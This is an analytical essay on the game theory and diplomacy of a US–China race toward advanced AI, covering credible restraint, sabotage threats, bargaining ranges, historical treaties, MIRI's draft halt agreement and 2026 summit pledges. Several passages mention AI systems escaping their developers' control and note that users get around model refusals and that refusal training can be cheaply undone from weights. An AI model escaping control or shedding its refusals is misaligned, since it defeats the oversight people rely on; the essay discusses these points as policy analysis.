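A leader that distrusts its rival's safety standards has even more reason to go first. Suppose the United States thinks its own system would be safe 80% of the time but a Chinese one only 60% of the time. With the earlier numbers, the American payoff from letting China deploy falls from −20 to −40, so the advantage of going first grows from 8 to 28. A larger potential disaster would increase it further. China could weaken this motive by showing that its projects are as safe as American ones, even without slowing them down.

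Promising the loser a share of the gains would also help. With the same numbers in Tan's formula, a share *S* of about 42% raises the value at which states rush to deploy from 10 to 60, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. In a race where waiting makes nobody safer, a credible promise to share the gains can matter more than a promise to pause.

### Whose restraint matters

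The models point to different commitments because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

| Model | Most useful commitment | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Restraint by both countries, if the danger is large enough | Either country can endanger both, and neither has a lead |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The follower's promise to pace once level, so that the leader will slow down first | Only the frontier is dangerous, and the follower can catch up |
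| Roussel and colleagues | The laggard's promise not to exploit a pause | The leader keeps much of its advantage while it pauses |
| Tan | The winner's promise to share | A rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system |

For the United States and China in late 2026, the assumption that the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down seems more realistic than Tan's assumption, as long as the American companies act together and China stays several months behind. It becomes less realistic as the gap closes, or if a Chinese company is willing to deploy a weaker but much less safe system.

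A Chinese pause would do little by itself to reduce the danger from American systems, but whether the United States slows down could still depend on what China promises to do after catching up. This is the commitment problem in Fearon's model of preventive war, with China as the rising power. The United States would give up its lead first, and China would have to keep its promise after it had grown stronger.

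## Whether either side can credibly promise restraint

A Chinese promise to hold back after catching up, or an American promise not to abuse a lead, would be useless if the other side's officials did not believe it. Threats also depend on a promise not to carry them out if the other side complies. Both powers can make some of these promises believable, but several steps that strengthen a threat weaken the promise that goes with it.

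### Why a threat needs a promise

Schelling's example was the warning "One more step and I shoot". As Cebul and colleagues quote him, this works as a threat only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

Suppose that stopping a project would cost the United States 4 and that a Chinese attack would cost it 10. China attacks with probability *t* if the project continues and with probability *q* if it stops. The United States can then expect to lose 10*t* by continuing and 4 + 10*q* by stopping, so it stops only if

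*t* − *q* > 40%.

If *t* is 80%, the threat works when *q* is 20% and fails when *q* is 50%. China could try to fix a failing threat by making it more credible, but this would help only if *t* rose by more than *q* did.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) models when states use threats and when they use assurances. Threats are widely useful because there is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to war, and a state can get a better deal within that range by raising the minimum it will accept. Assurances are necessary only when war would occur without them, either because the two sides don't value the available compromises enough or because power is shifting. A contest over AI could meet both conditions, since a partial pause might leave China almost as frightened as no pause, and a successful AI project could shift power quickly.

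Kydd and McManus also consider false assurances, such as Hitler's in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. He said the region was his last territorial demand in Europe. Czechoslovakia gave it up, along with its border fortifications, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. American officials might see a pause as a similar concession, because if China used it to catch up, the United States would find the next demand harder to refuse.

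### The leader's promise not to dominate

The promise that matters most to China is that the United States would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, calls such a use "trampling" and examines how the United States could make the promise believable. The United States could keep this promise and still develop the AI systems that would make trampling possible.

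In the formal model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival, China, does not know which. China can start a preventive war before the United States gains its advantage. Suppose this war gives each side a payoff of −20. If the United States gains the advantage and leaves China alone, both get 0. If it tramples China, China gets −100, while an aggressive American government gets 50 and a restrained one gets 0.

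Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek and add foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of trampling.

| Mechanism | What the United States pays | AI example | Would it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A penalty later, only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
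| Sunk cost | A sum now, whatever it does later | A large research project on making models obey such a rule | No |
| Installment cost | Further sums later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of keeping that project going | No |
| Reducible cost | A sum now, which it recovers by keeping its promise | AI chips placed under another country's control | Yes, if losing the chips would cost it at least 50 |
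| Foreclosure guarantee | The loss of an option | Models that refuse to help attack another country | Yes, if the guarantee works |

A government could spend heavily on restraint and prove nothing, because an aggressive government could have even more reason to spend the same amount. Suppose the research project costs 10 and would persuade China not to attack, and that either type of government would lose 20 in a war. A restrained government would pay, since it would rather lose 10 than 20. An aggressive government would gain 50 if China did not attack, so it would also pay and end up with 40. Only a cost above 70 would deter it, but a restrained government would refuse to pay anything above 20.

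Sacrifices are less informative when the United States offers reassurance than they were in the earlier example of brinkmanship. This is because a US government of the kind China fears has more to gain from reassuring China than one it need not fear, whereas in the brinkmanship example the desperate government had more to gain than the bluffing one.

A penalty for breaking the promise gives both kinds of government a reason to behave the same way, so it doesn't usually reveal which kind China faces either. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive government would rather fight early than hold back and let its rival catch up. Such a government might refuse a penalty large enough to hold it back, and refusing would reveal that it is aggressive.

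### Shrinking penalties and changing governments

An aggressive US government would weigh the penalty for breaking its promise of restraint at the time it could do so, when the United States would be far more powerful than it is now. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it is one form of a rising power's inability to commit to how it will act later.

Patell and Guest doubt that concern for its reputation would be enough on its own to make the United States keep a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need them. Reputation would still have some value, they think, since even a dominant United States might prefer admiration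 to ruling as a tyrant. Material penalties can also shrink. For example, the threat of losing assets that the United States values at 60 might be enough to protect China today. If AI then made the country so rich that it valued those assets at a tenth as much, the penalty would be only 6.

The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that the government's aims can change. Suppose China is certain that the current administration is restrained, but thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States will have become aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. China then loses *p* × 100 on average if it waits and 20 if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is at most 20%. In general, China waits only if *p* is no higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled.

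Elections alone could push *p* above this limit. If each presidential election brought a 10% chance of a government that would break the promise, the total chance would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three. China would wait if it expected two elections before the breakthrough, but not if it expected three. The same officials might also change their minds as domination came within reach, and nobody has experience holding that much power. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy could help by giving China fresh evidence of American aims, though private assurances are weak evidence because they are so easy to make.

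### What the United States could do now

Some available steps would make it harder for one president to break the promise alone. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another country, but the law would have to be worded to cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and last less than a week. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress could also tighten the rules for covert action, which currently let a president inform only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or give notice afterward "in a timely fashion".

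Another option is to stop the defense secretary from omitting information about AI-derived weapons from reports to Congress. Measures like this might alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because a change in reporting rules is only weak evidence that a decisive strategic advantage is coming. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. In the example, a reputational penalty of 5 would not stop an aggressive government on its own, but it would if other measures added another 45.

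Most of that 45 would probably have to come from something valuable that the United States could lose. Usually this is done through escrow, where a third party holds an asset and returns it if the owner keeps a promise. But an aggressive government could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. AI chips could avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely. The United States could leave a large number of chips in a country it does not control, run its models on them over the internet, and never need them back. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them.

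This arrangement differs from spreading chips among several friendly countries to protect them, which a leader might do to make its progress hard to reverse. Chips work as a deposit only if the host can take them and the United States cannot take them back by force. Patell and Guest point out that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on China, so the United States would have to strike China and the host at once.

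Choosing the size of the deposit is harder. A deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, but one large enough to matter then might be politically impossible now. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But probably no artifact is precious enough to stop a government that wanted to dominate the world.

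A foreclosure guarantee would make a government unable to break its promise, however much it stood to gain. But nobody yet knows how to build a model that reliably refuses to help attack another country. Users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. China would also have to be sure there was no secret second model. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help train a successor with no such limits.

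Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest controls that operate on the AI hardware itself, which states might use to guarantee that AI development would not significantly change the balance of power among the major states. This would reassure China more than a promise of restraint, because the United States would never gain the advantage. But the United States would also have to give up much more than it would under a promise, because it would lose the main strategic benefit of being ahead. The technology could take several more years to develop.

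### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest say that fully reassuring a rival that already expects to be trampled might take both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They think the rival is more likely to be unsure, in which case partial reassurance might be enough.

Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of being trampled, which is above the 20% limit, so China attacks. If American measures reduce the 50% to 40%, the total falls to 19.2% and China waits. The American promise then prevents a war even though China still thinks the United States might well break it.

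The promise also only needs to last until China catches up or finds another way to protect itself. The more China would lose in a war, the less reassurance it needs. If it would lose 60 instead of 20, it would tolerate a 60% chance of being trampled. Nuclear weapons may therefore remove most of the need for reassurance, leaving promises to cover the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja take the opposite view, that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. A bare assurance would indeed achieve little, but distrust alone does not prove their argument, because a state that distrusts its rival may still find waiting less dangerous than attacking. A more serious problem is that the United States cannot see how close China is to the limit, so it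 might learn that its measures were inadequate only when China attacked.

### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. Many Americans would object to offering an adversary any concessions about the adversary's security. But Patell and Guest argue that to lower the risk of war, the United States would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They add that at some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

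This is a good answer for a government that does not want to dominate China. In the example, such a government gives up nothing it values and avoids a loss of 20. The objection is correct for a government that does want to dominate, because it would give up 50. People therefore disagree about restraint partly because they disagree about whether the United States should use its power to dominate China.

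If the United States developed reliable ways to bind itself, it might also find it hard to limit them to one promise. China could demand others, such as a promise not to defend Taiwan. Patell and Guest list this among the open questions. They also say that the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic mechanisms today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

### What the laggard can promise

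China would need to promise not to sprint ahead during an American pause, and not to sabotage American projects once the United States had complied with Chinese demands. Patell and Guest wrote about American promises and left those of other countries to future research, but their scheme can also be applied to China's.

A Chinese promise not to sprint is more believable because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that Washington might be able to cut off if China broke its promise. Suppose China values sprinting at 8 and this access at 10. It would then keep its promise. But if Chinese chipmakers learned to replace half of the foreign computing power during the pause, the value of access would fall to 5 and China would sprint. This is the power shift problem again, with China as the country that outgrows the penalty. American chip restrictions could also shrink the penalty, since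 Washington cannot threaten to take away access that it has already removed.

China could also put some of its own chips under a third country's control. China has far less computing power than the United States, so depositing 100,000 chips would be a greater sacrifice for China, and American officials might take it more seriously as a result.

Even an honest Chinese government would find it difficult to show that nobody was sprinting. It could open its large data centers to foreign evaluators or publish their electricity use, but it could not easily prove that it had declared every chip, because so many were smuggled in that the government itself may not know where they all are. The United States could limit its risk by pausing for a month at a time and checking China's compliance before each extension. If China broke its promise, the United States would then lose about a month of its lead,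 plus whatever progress China had hidden.

The promise not to sabotage is easier to believe for some kinds of attack than for others. In the earlier sabotage example, an attack was barely worthwhile for China. After an American pause, a further delay would be worth less to China. If it were worth 4 instead of 20, an attack that worked half the time would gain China only 2 on average, far less than its expected loss of 9 from the risk of war. But a covert attack with a 0.5% chance of leading to war would carry an expected loss of only 0.45, so it would still be worthwhile if it could achieve the same delay. American officials could therefore reasonably believe a promise not to fire missiles at their data centers but doubt a promise not to hack them.

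China might try to prove its good faith by revealing malicious code it had planted in American systems, but the United States could not be sure that China had revealed all of it. A full disclosure would also leave China with less to threaten if the United States resumed the project. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and these failures would add to the suspicion because China could not prove it had not caused them. Covert sabotage would pose the same problem for the mutual promises not to attack that Mazarr proposes.

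Chinese access to American systems could help the United States make its own promise of restraint credible. Patell and Guest imagine a kill switch that would cut the power to important American military data centers if the United States launched a first strike. They note that China may already have a crude version of this, because American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to critical infrastructure. If China can switch off the power, it can punish an American betrayal, but it can also use the same access to break its own promise not to sabotage.

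### When a stronger threat makes a weaker promise

Delegation shows the conflict most clearly, because it can make war more likely and the threat less effective. Suppose Beijing at first controls the decision to attack, and the United States puts the chance of an attack at 60% if it continues the project and 10% if it stops. The difference is 50 percentage points, more than the 40 needed to make the United States stop, so it stops. Beijing then hands the decision to local commanders to make the threat more frightening. The United States now puts the chance of an attack at 90% if it continues, but 55% if it stops, because the commanders might attack anyway. The difference falls to 35 points, so the United States continues the project.

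An automatic response would avoid this if it switched itself off as soon as the rival complied. But it would need to detect compliance, and nothing can yet reliably detect that a training run has stopped. Physical events are easier to detect. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and point out that a simpler limit, such as having a missile disable itself over Chinese territory, would be harder to fool. The missile would only have to determine its location. Automatic devices may therefore be better suited to promises about weapons than about AI development.

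Each side would still have a reason to feed the device false information. If American computers locked themselves whenever sensors reported an American first strike, an enemy could fake the report. Letting American officials override the lock would solve that problem, but an aggressive American government could then use the override to strike first.

Private companies create a similar conflict for the United States. American officials can make their refusal to stop more believable by saying that they do not control the laboratories, but if that is true, they cannot credibly promise China a pause either. A law that let the government halt training would make such a promise more credible but remove the excuse. China has the opposite problem, because its influence over its companies makes a promise to restrain them more plausible, but it could not convincingly claim to be unable to stop one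 that raced ahead with development.

Private ownership of AI companies may do little to reassure China about American intentions. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts reacted when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The analysts consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

Cebul and colleagues argue that a powerful state's threats are more credible because it is more likely to win a fight, but its assurances are less credible because it could easily make another demand later. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan, and promised peaceful relations in return. They varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether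 China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise less so. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so they were less willing to resist. A record of restraint was the only thing in the experiment that made the promise more believable. When China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, respondents found its threat no weaker and were about 13% less willing to resist. However, members of the public answering questions about islands may not reason like leaders who fear for their country's survival.

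The American record is mixed. According to Cebul and colleagues, before Muammar Gadhafi dismantled Libya's nuclear program in the 2000s, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government. A Chinese official who remembers this will want more than an American vow about superintelligence. Nor will a Chinese vow about sabotage be enough for American officials who suspect China of hacking their infrastructure. Either government could begin to improve its reputation by keeping smaller promises that the other can check, such as a promise to report accidents promptly through the AI incident channel they agreed on in September.

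## What agreement an unequal pair of powers can reach

Even if Washington and Beijing believed each other's promises, they would still have to agree on what to promise. Neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than having no deal. A commitment can therefore change the terms by changing what each side expects to get if the talks fail.

### How commitments move the terms

Suppose the two countries are dividing something worth 100, such as the future benefits of advanced AI. Without a deal, the United States can expect 55 and China 15, and the other 30 is lost to accidents, duplicated work and the risk of war. The United States will refuse any share below 55 and China any share below 15, so the American share cannot be more than 85. Both countries would prefer any division that gives the United States between 55 and 85 to no deal.

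A credible Chinese threat of sabotage lowers what the United States can expect without a deal. If that value falls to 40, the American share under a deal can be between 40 and 85. Irreversible American progress likewise lowers what China can expect without a deal. If China's value then falls to 5, the range widens to between 40 and 95.

| Who has committed | US without a deal | China without a deal | Possible American share | American share if they split the gain equally | Wasted if talks fail |
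|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 15 | 55–85 | 70 | 30 |
| China only | 40 | 15 | 40–85 | 62.5 | 45 |
| United States only | 55 | 5 | 55–95 | 75 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 40–95 | 67.5 | 55 |

Each country gets better terms if it is the only one to commit. If both commit, the American share ends up close to where it started, but failed talks now waste nearly twice as much.

A wider range contains more possible deals, but it can also give a country more reason to hold out for a better one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon showed that states are less tempted to cheat on an agreement when they expect to benefit from it for many years. But they also bargain harder over its terms, because they will have to live with them for all that time.

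Suppose each country receives its share every year, and the United States offers China 25. China can accept, or it can hold out for a year at its no-deal value of 15 and hope that the United States then offers 35. Holding out costs China 10. If the arrangement ends three years from now, success would bring an extra 10 in each of the two remaining years, so China needs a more than 50% chance of success. If the arrangement ends in 11 years, it needs a chance of just more than 10%.

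A threat of sabotage strengthens this temptation. If the threat makes the United States willing to settle for as little as 40, China might hope for 50 instead of 35, and a 4% chance of success would justify the wait. American progress weakens the temptation. If that progress cuts China's no-deal value to 5, China loses 20 by waiting a year, and the chance of success must be at least 8% to justify the wait.

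### Four kinds of limit

Negotiators would choose among specific limits on AI, which would affect the capability gap in different ways. Suppose American capability is 100 on some index and Chinese capability is 80.

| Limit | United States afterward | China afterward | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | 100 | 80 | The leader, which keeps its lead |
| Pause until the laggard catches up | 100 | 100 | The laggard |
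| Fixed ratio of 5 to 4, with both growing by half | 150 | 120 | The leader, whose lead grows from 20 to 30 |
| Shared ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | The laggard, which has more room to grow |

The last column compares each limit with today's gap, but a government would compare it with the future it expects without a deal. A freeze is attractive to China if it expects to fall further behind, as some commentators predicted in late November. It is less attractive if China expects more surprises like Kimi K3, because a freeze would take away its chance to catch up.

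Commitments can determine which of these limits both countries would accept. Suppose that the American share of the stake would be 90 under a freeze, 75 under a ratio, 60 under a ceiling and 50 under a catch-up pause. With no commitments, both countries would accept an American share between 55 and 85, so only the ratio and the ceiling are possible. The sabotage threat makes the pause possible by lowering the American minimum to 40. Irreversible progress makes the freeze possible by lowering China's minimum share to 5. If both countries commit, all four limits are possible, which gives the two governments more options to negotiate over.

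The limits also differ in how well they reduce danger. A ratio alone lets both countries keep advancing, so it doesn't reduce the risk that a system might escape its developer's control. A ceiling or a freeze would address that risk, and OpenAI's proposal for successive limits on superintelligence is in effect a series of shared ceilings. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives conditions under which a leader would choose a catch-up pause on its own, but a government that cares about its rank would find such a pause harder to accept than a firm that cares only about profits.

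Governments also need something they can count, so a treaty would probably limit chips or the computing power used for training. Limits based on current shares of the world's AI computing power would allow the United States about seven times as much as China, which any Chinese leader would find hard to defend at home. An equal ceiling on training looks fairer, but the country with better algorithms would get a stronger model from the same amount of computing.

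### The Baruch Plan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy and inspect all countries for violations. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system was working.

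The Soviet Union objected to this order because it would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States was still armed. Even if the Americans later destroyed their bombs, they would still know how to build more. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

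An AI freeze would put China in a similar position, since the United States would keep its models and the knowledge of how it made them. The Soviet refusal also shows how much agreement depends on what the trailing power can get without a deal. The Soviet Union was only three years from a bomb, so waiting was worth more to it than many Americans supposed. If China expects to match American models within a year or so, it would likewise have little reason to accept permanent inferiority.

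In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the weaker side accepted a lower limit. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, some of them still under construction. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy accepted lower limits than Japan.

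Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers learned from its diplomatic cables that Tokyo would accept 60% rather than let the conference fail, so the American negotiators refused to go higher. In terms of the example, they had learned Japan's no-deal value. That value was low because American shipyards could outbuild Japan's, as Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, understood.

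In return, Japan also got a commitment from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This made it harder for either to fight near Japan, so a smaller navy could still protect the country. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union no comparable security during the transition. An unequal AI agreement would probably need to offer similar security, such as limits on the military uses of AI that China fears most.

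Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The ratio had also covered only the largest ships, so the navies competed by building cruisers. AI companies would redirect their efforts even more easily. If a treaty limited the computing power they used for training, they could put more work into algorithms.

### What inspectors would learn

The naval powers could count each other's battleships without sending inspectors into the shipyards. An AI treaty would need closer inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but if they see too much, the state becomes less secure. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer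 a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers' arming between the world wars, and the Cold War.

This could happen in AI. In the earlier sabotage example, China's threat was a bluff at a 40% chance of success but credible at 50%. Chinese inspectors checking that the United States was keeping its promise might learn enough about the cooling and power supply of American data centers to raise the chance to 50%. Allowing the inspections would then have made the United States more vulnerable to sabotage.

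China has different information to protect. Inspectors who counted its chips would learn how many were smuggled and how short of computing power it is. American negotiators could then estimate how badly China needed a deal, as they once did with Japan.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe argue that agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses are also harder to reach when inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI. The same data center can run a customer-service chatbot or train a military model, and inspectors looking for military training would see a great deal of commercial information.

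Two rivals that cannot inspect each other thoroughly may still agree to keep a technology from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons when they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while keeping their own arsenals. Vaynman and Volpe's phrase "AI cartel" suggests a similar bargain between Washington and Beijing. It would recognize China as one of the two leading powers without requiring the United States to give up its lead. But China would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models, yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing using open-source AI to court the rest of the world.

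### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed proposal for a joint halt and includes the text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would be the first members of its executive council, and the coalition would try to recruit every other country.

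The treaty would set one ceiling for everyone, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

This limit is far below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

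To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A group hiding that many chips could therefore do only limited unapproved training.

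A government could hide many more chips. If 1% of the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China went uncounted, they could reach the prohibited level in about three and a half days and match the computing power used to train GPT-4 in about ten weeks. That is still far less than the newest models use, but newer algorithms would get more out of the same computing power.

For this reason, the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. At first, inspectors would also have continuous physical access to the chips, which is the kind of exposure Coe and Vaynman warn about. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later make inspections less intrusive.

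The draft addresses the gap by setting the same limit on new training for both countries and nearly freezing existing capability. The United States would keep better models and far more chips to run them on, but would give up the chance to extend its lead. China would stay behind, but it would no longer have to fear a sudden American breakthrough. Seats on the council would give China equal standing, and each country could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

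China might still worry about how the treaty would end, because American companies would restart with more chips and experience if the restrictions were simply lifted. Scher and colleagues suggest that ending the halt might depend on an internationally monitored AI project and strong evidence that researchers had solved the safety problem. A shared project would make America's original lead less important.

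The draft would also let members sabotage a violator's work, after first trying diplomacy and sanctions. Sabotage, which a laggard now has to threaten alone, would become a penalty that both countries had accepted in advance. The leader would have the same right against the laggard.

Scher and colleagues reject a pause by the United States alone because they think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty they propose. Their case depends on a danger that would lower both countries' no-deal values without anyone making a threat. If each government believed that a race had a 50% chance of destroying everything, the American value in the first example would fall from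 55 to 27.5 and the Chinese value from 15 to 7.5. The range would then run from 27.5 to 92.5, which is wider than either country's commitment alone made it.

### What the governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI became more prominent each time. Their agreements cover communication, testing and human control over military action, but don't limit how fast either country develops AI.

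In Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) went further, reporting without a named source that they had agreed on "shared guardrails". The official records give little support for this, since neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump confirmed that guardrails had been on the agenda, which The Next Web interpreted as more a procedural signal than a new policy.

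The Washington meeting in September produced a written commitment. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version calls the same arrangement a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026), but neither term specifies which incidents officials should report.

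Lonergan argues that these steps are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidental escalation less likely. They could be useful for that purpose. For example, a warning that an AI system has escaped its developer's control might keep the other government from mistaking the resulting cyberattack for a deliberate one.

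Before the third meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

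Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most specific pledge from the meeting, and it extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only a general statement by Xi that AI must always remain under human control.

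### What China says about slowing down

Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor its list of the September agreements mentions slowing down. Xi asked for more communication and coordination on safety, which went further than Trump, who used the meeting to reject global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a laggard risks little by calling for safeguards, since it has less to lose if they slow frontier development. China's current five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

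The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

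The essay makes it more plausible that some people near the top of the party would value a joint limit for its own sake. But an essay in a party journal is still far from an offer, and it does not commit Beijing to any particular response. A government that feared an intelligence explosion could seek an agreement, try to reach one first, or prepare to sabotage the leader.

### Why they came to the table

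The public record contains little evidence that commitment tactics produced the talks. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", and The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted they would be happening if China were ahead. He expected to base the rules on American practices and then spread them to the rest of the world. A leading power that thinks it can write the rules has a reason to negotiate even if the trailing power makes no threats.

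Trump said in September that the lead also gave Washington a reason to offer very little. Earlier that month, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Officials who believe this will put a high value on having no deal as long as they expect to win.

Both governments also had reasons to fear accidents and misuse. Anthropic's Mythos had shown in April how good AI was becoming at hacking, and in May Bessent was working with the largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. By September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The United States itself proposed the incident channel (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*,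 2026). Fear of accidents explains this better than Chinese pressure does, because a warning channel would do little to satisfy a rival threatening sabotage.

Trade talks probably helped as well. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials were already meeting to discuss tariffs, so they could add AI with little extra effort. This also makes the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. After Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts doubted whether the wider détente would survive an unfinished tariff deal and new American restrictions on chips.

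Those restrictions are the closest thing in the record to a leader's commitment tactic. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. This worsened China's position without asking for anything in return. But the governments had arranged the November meeting in September, so the new rules could not have brought China to it. They may affect later talks if China comes to need an agreement more.

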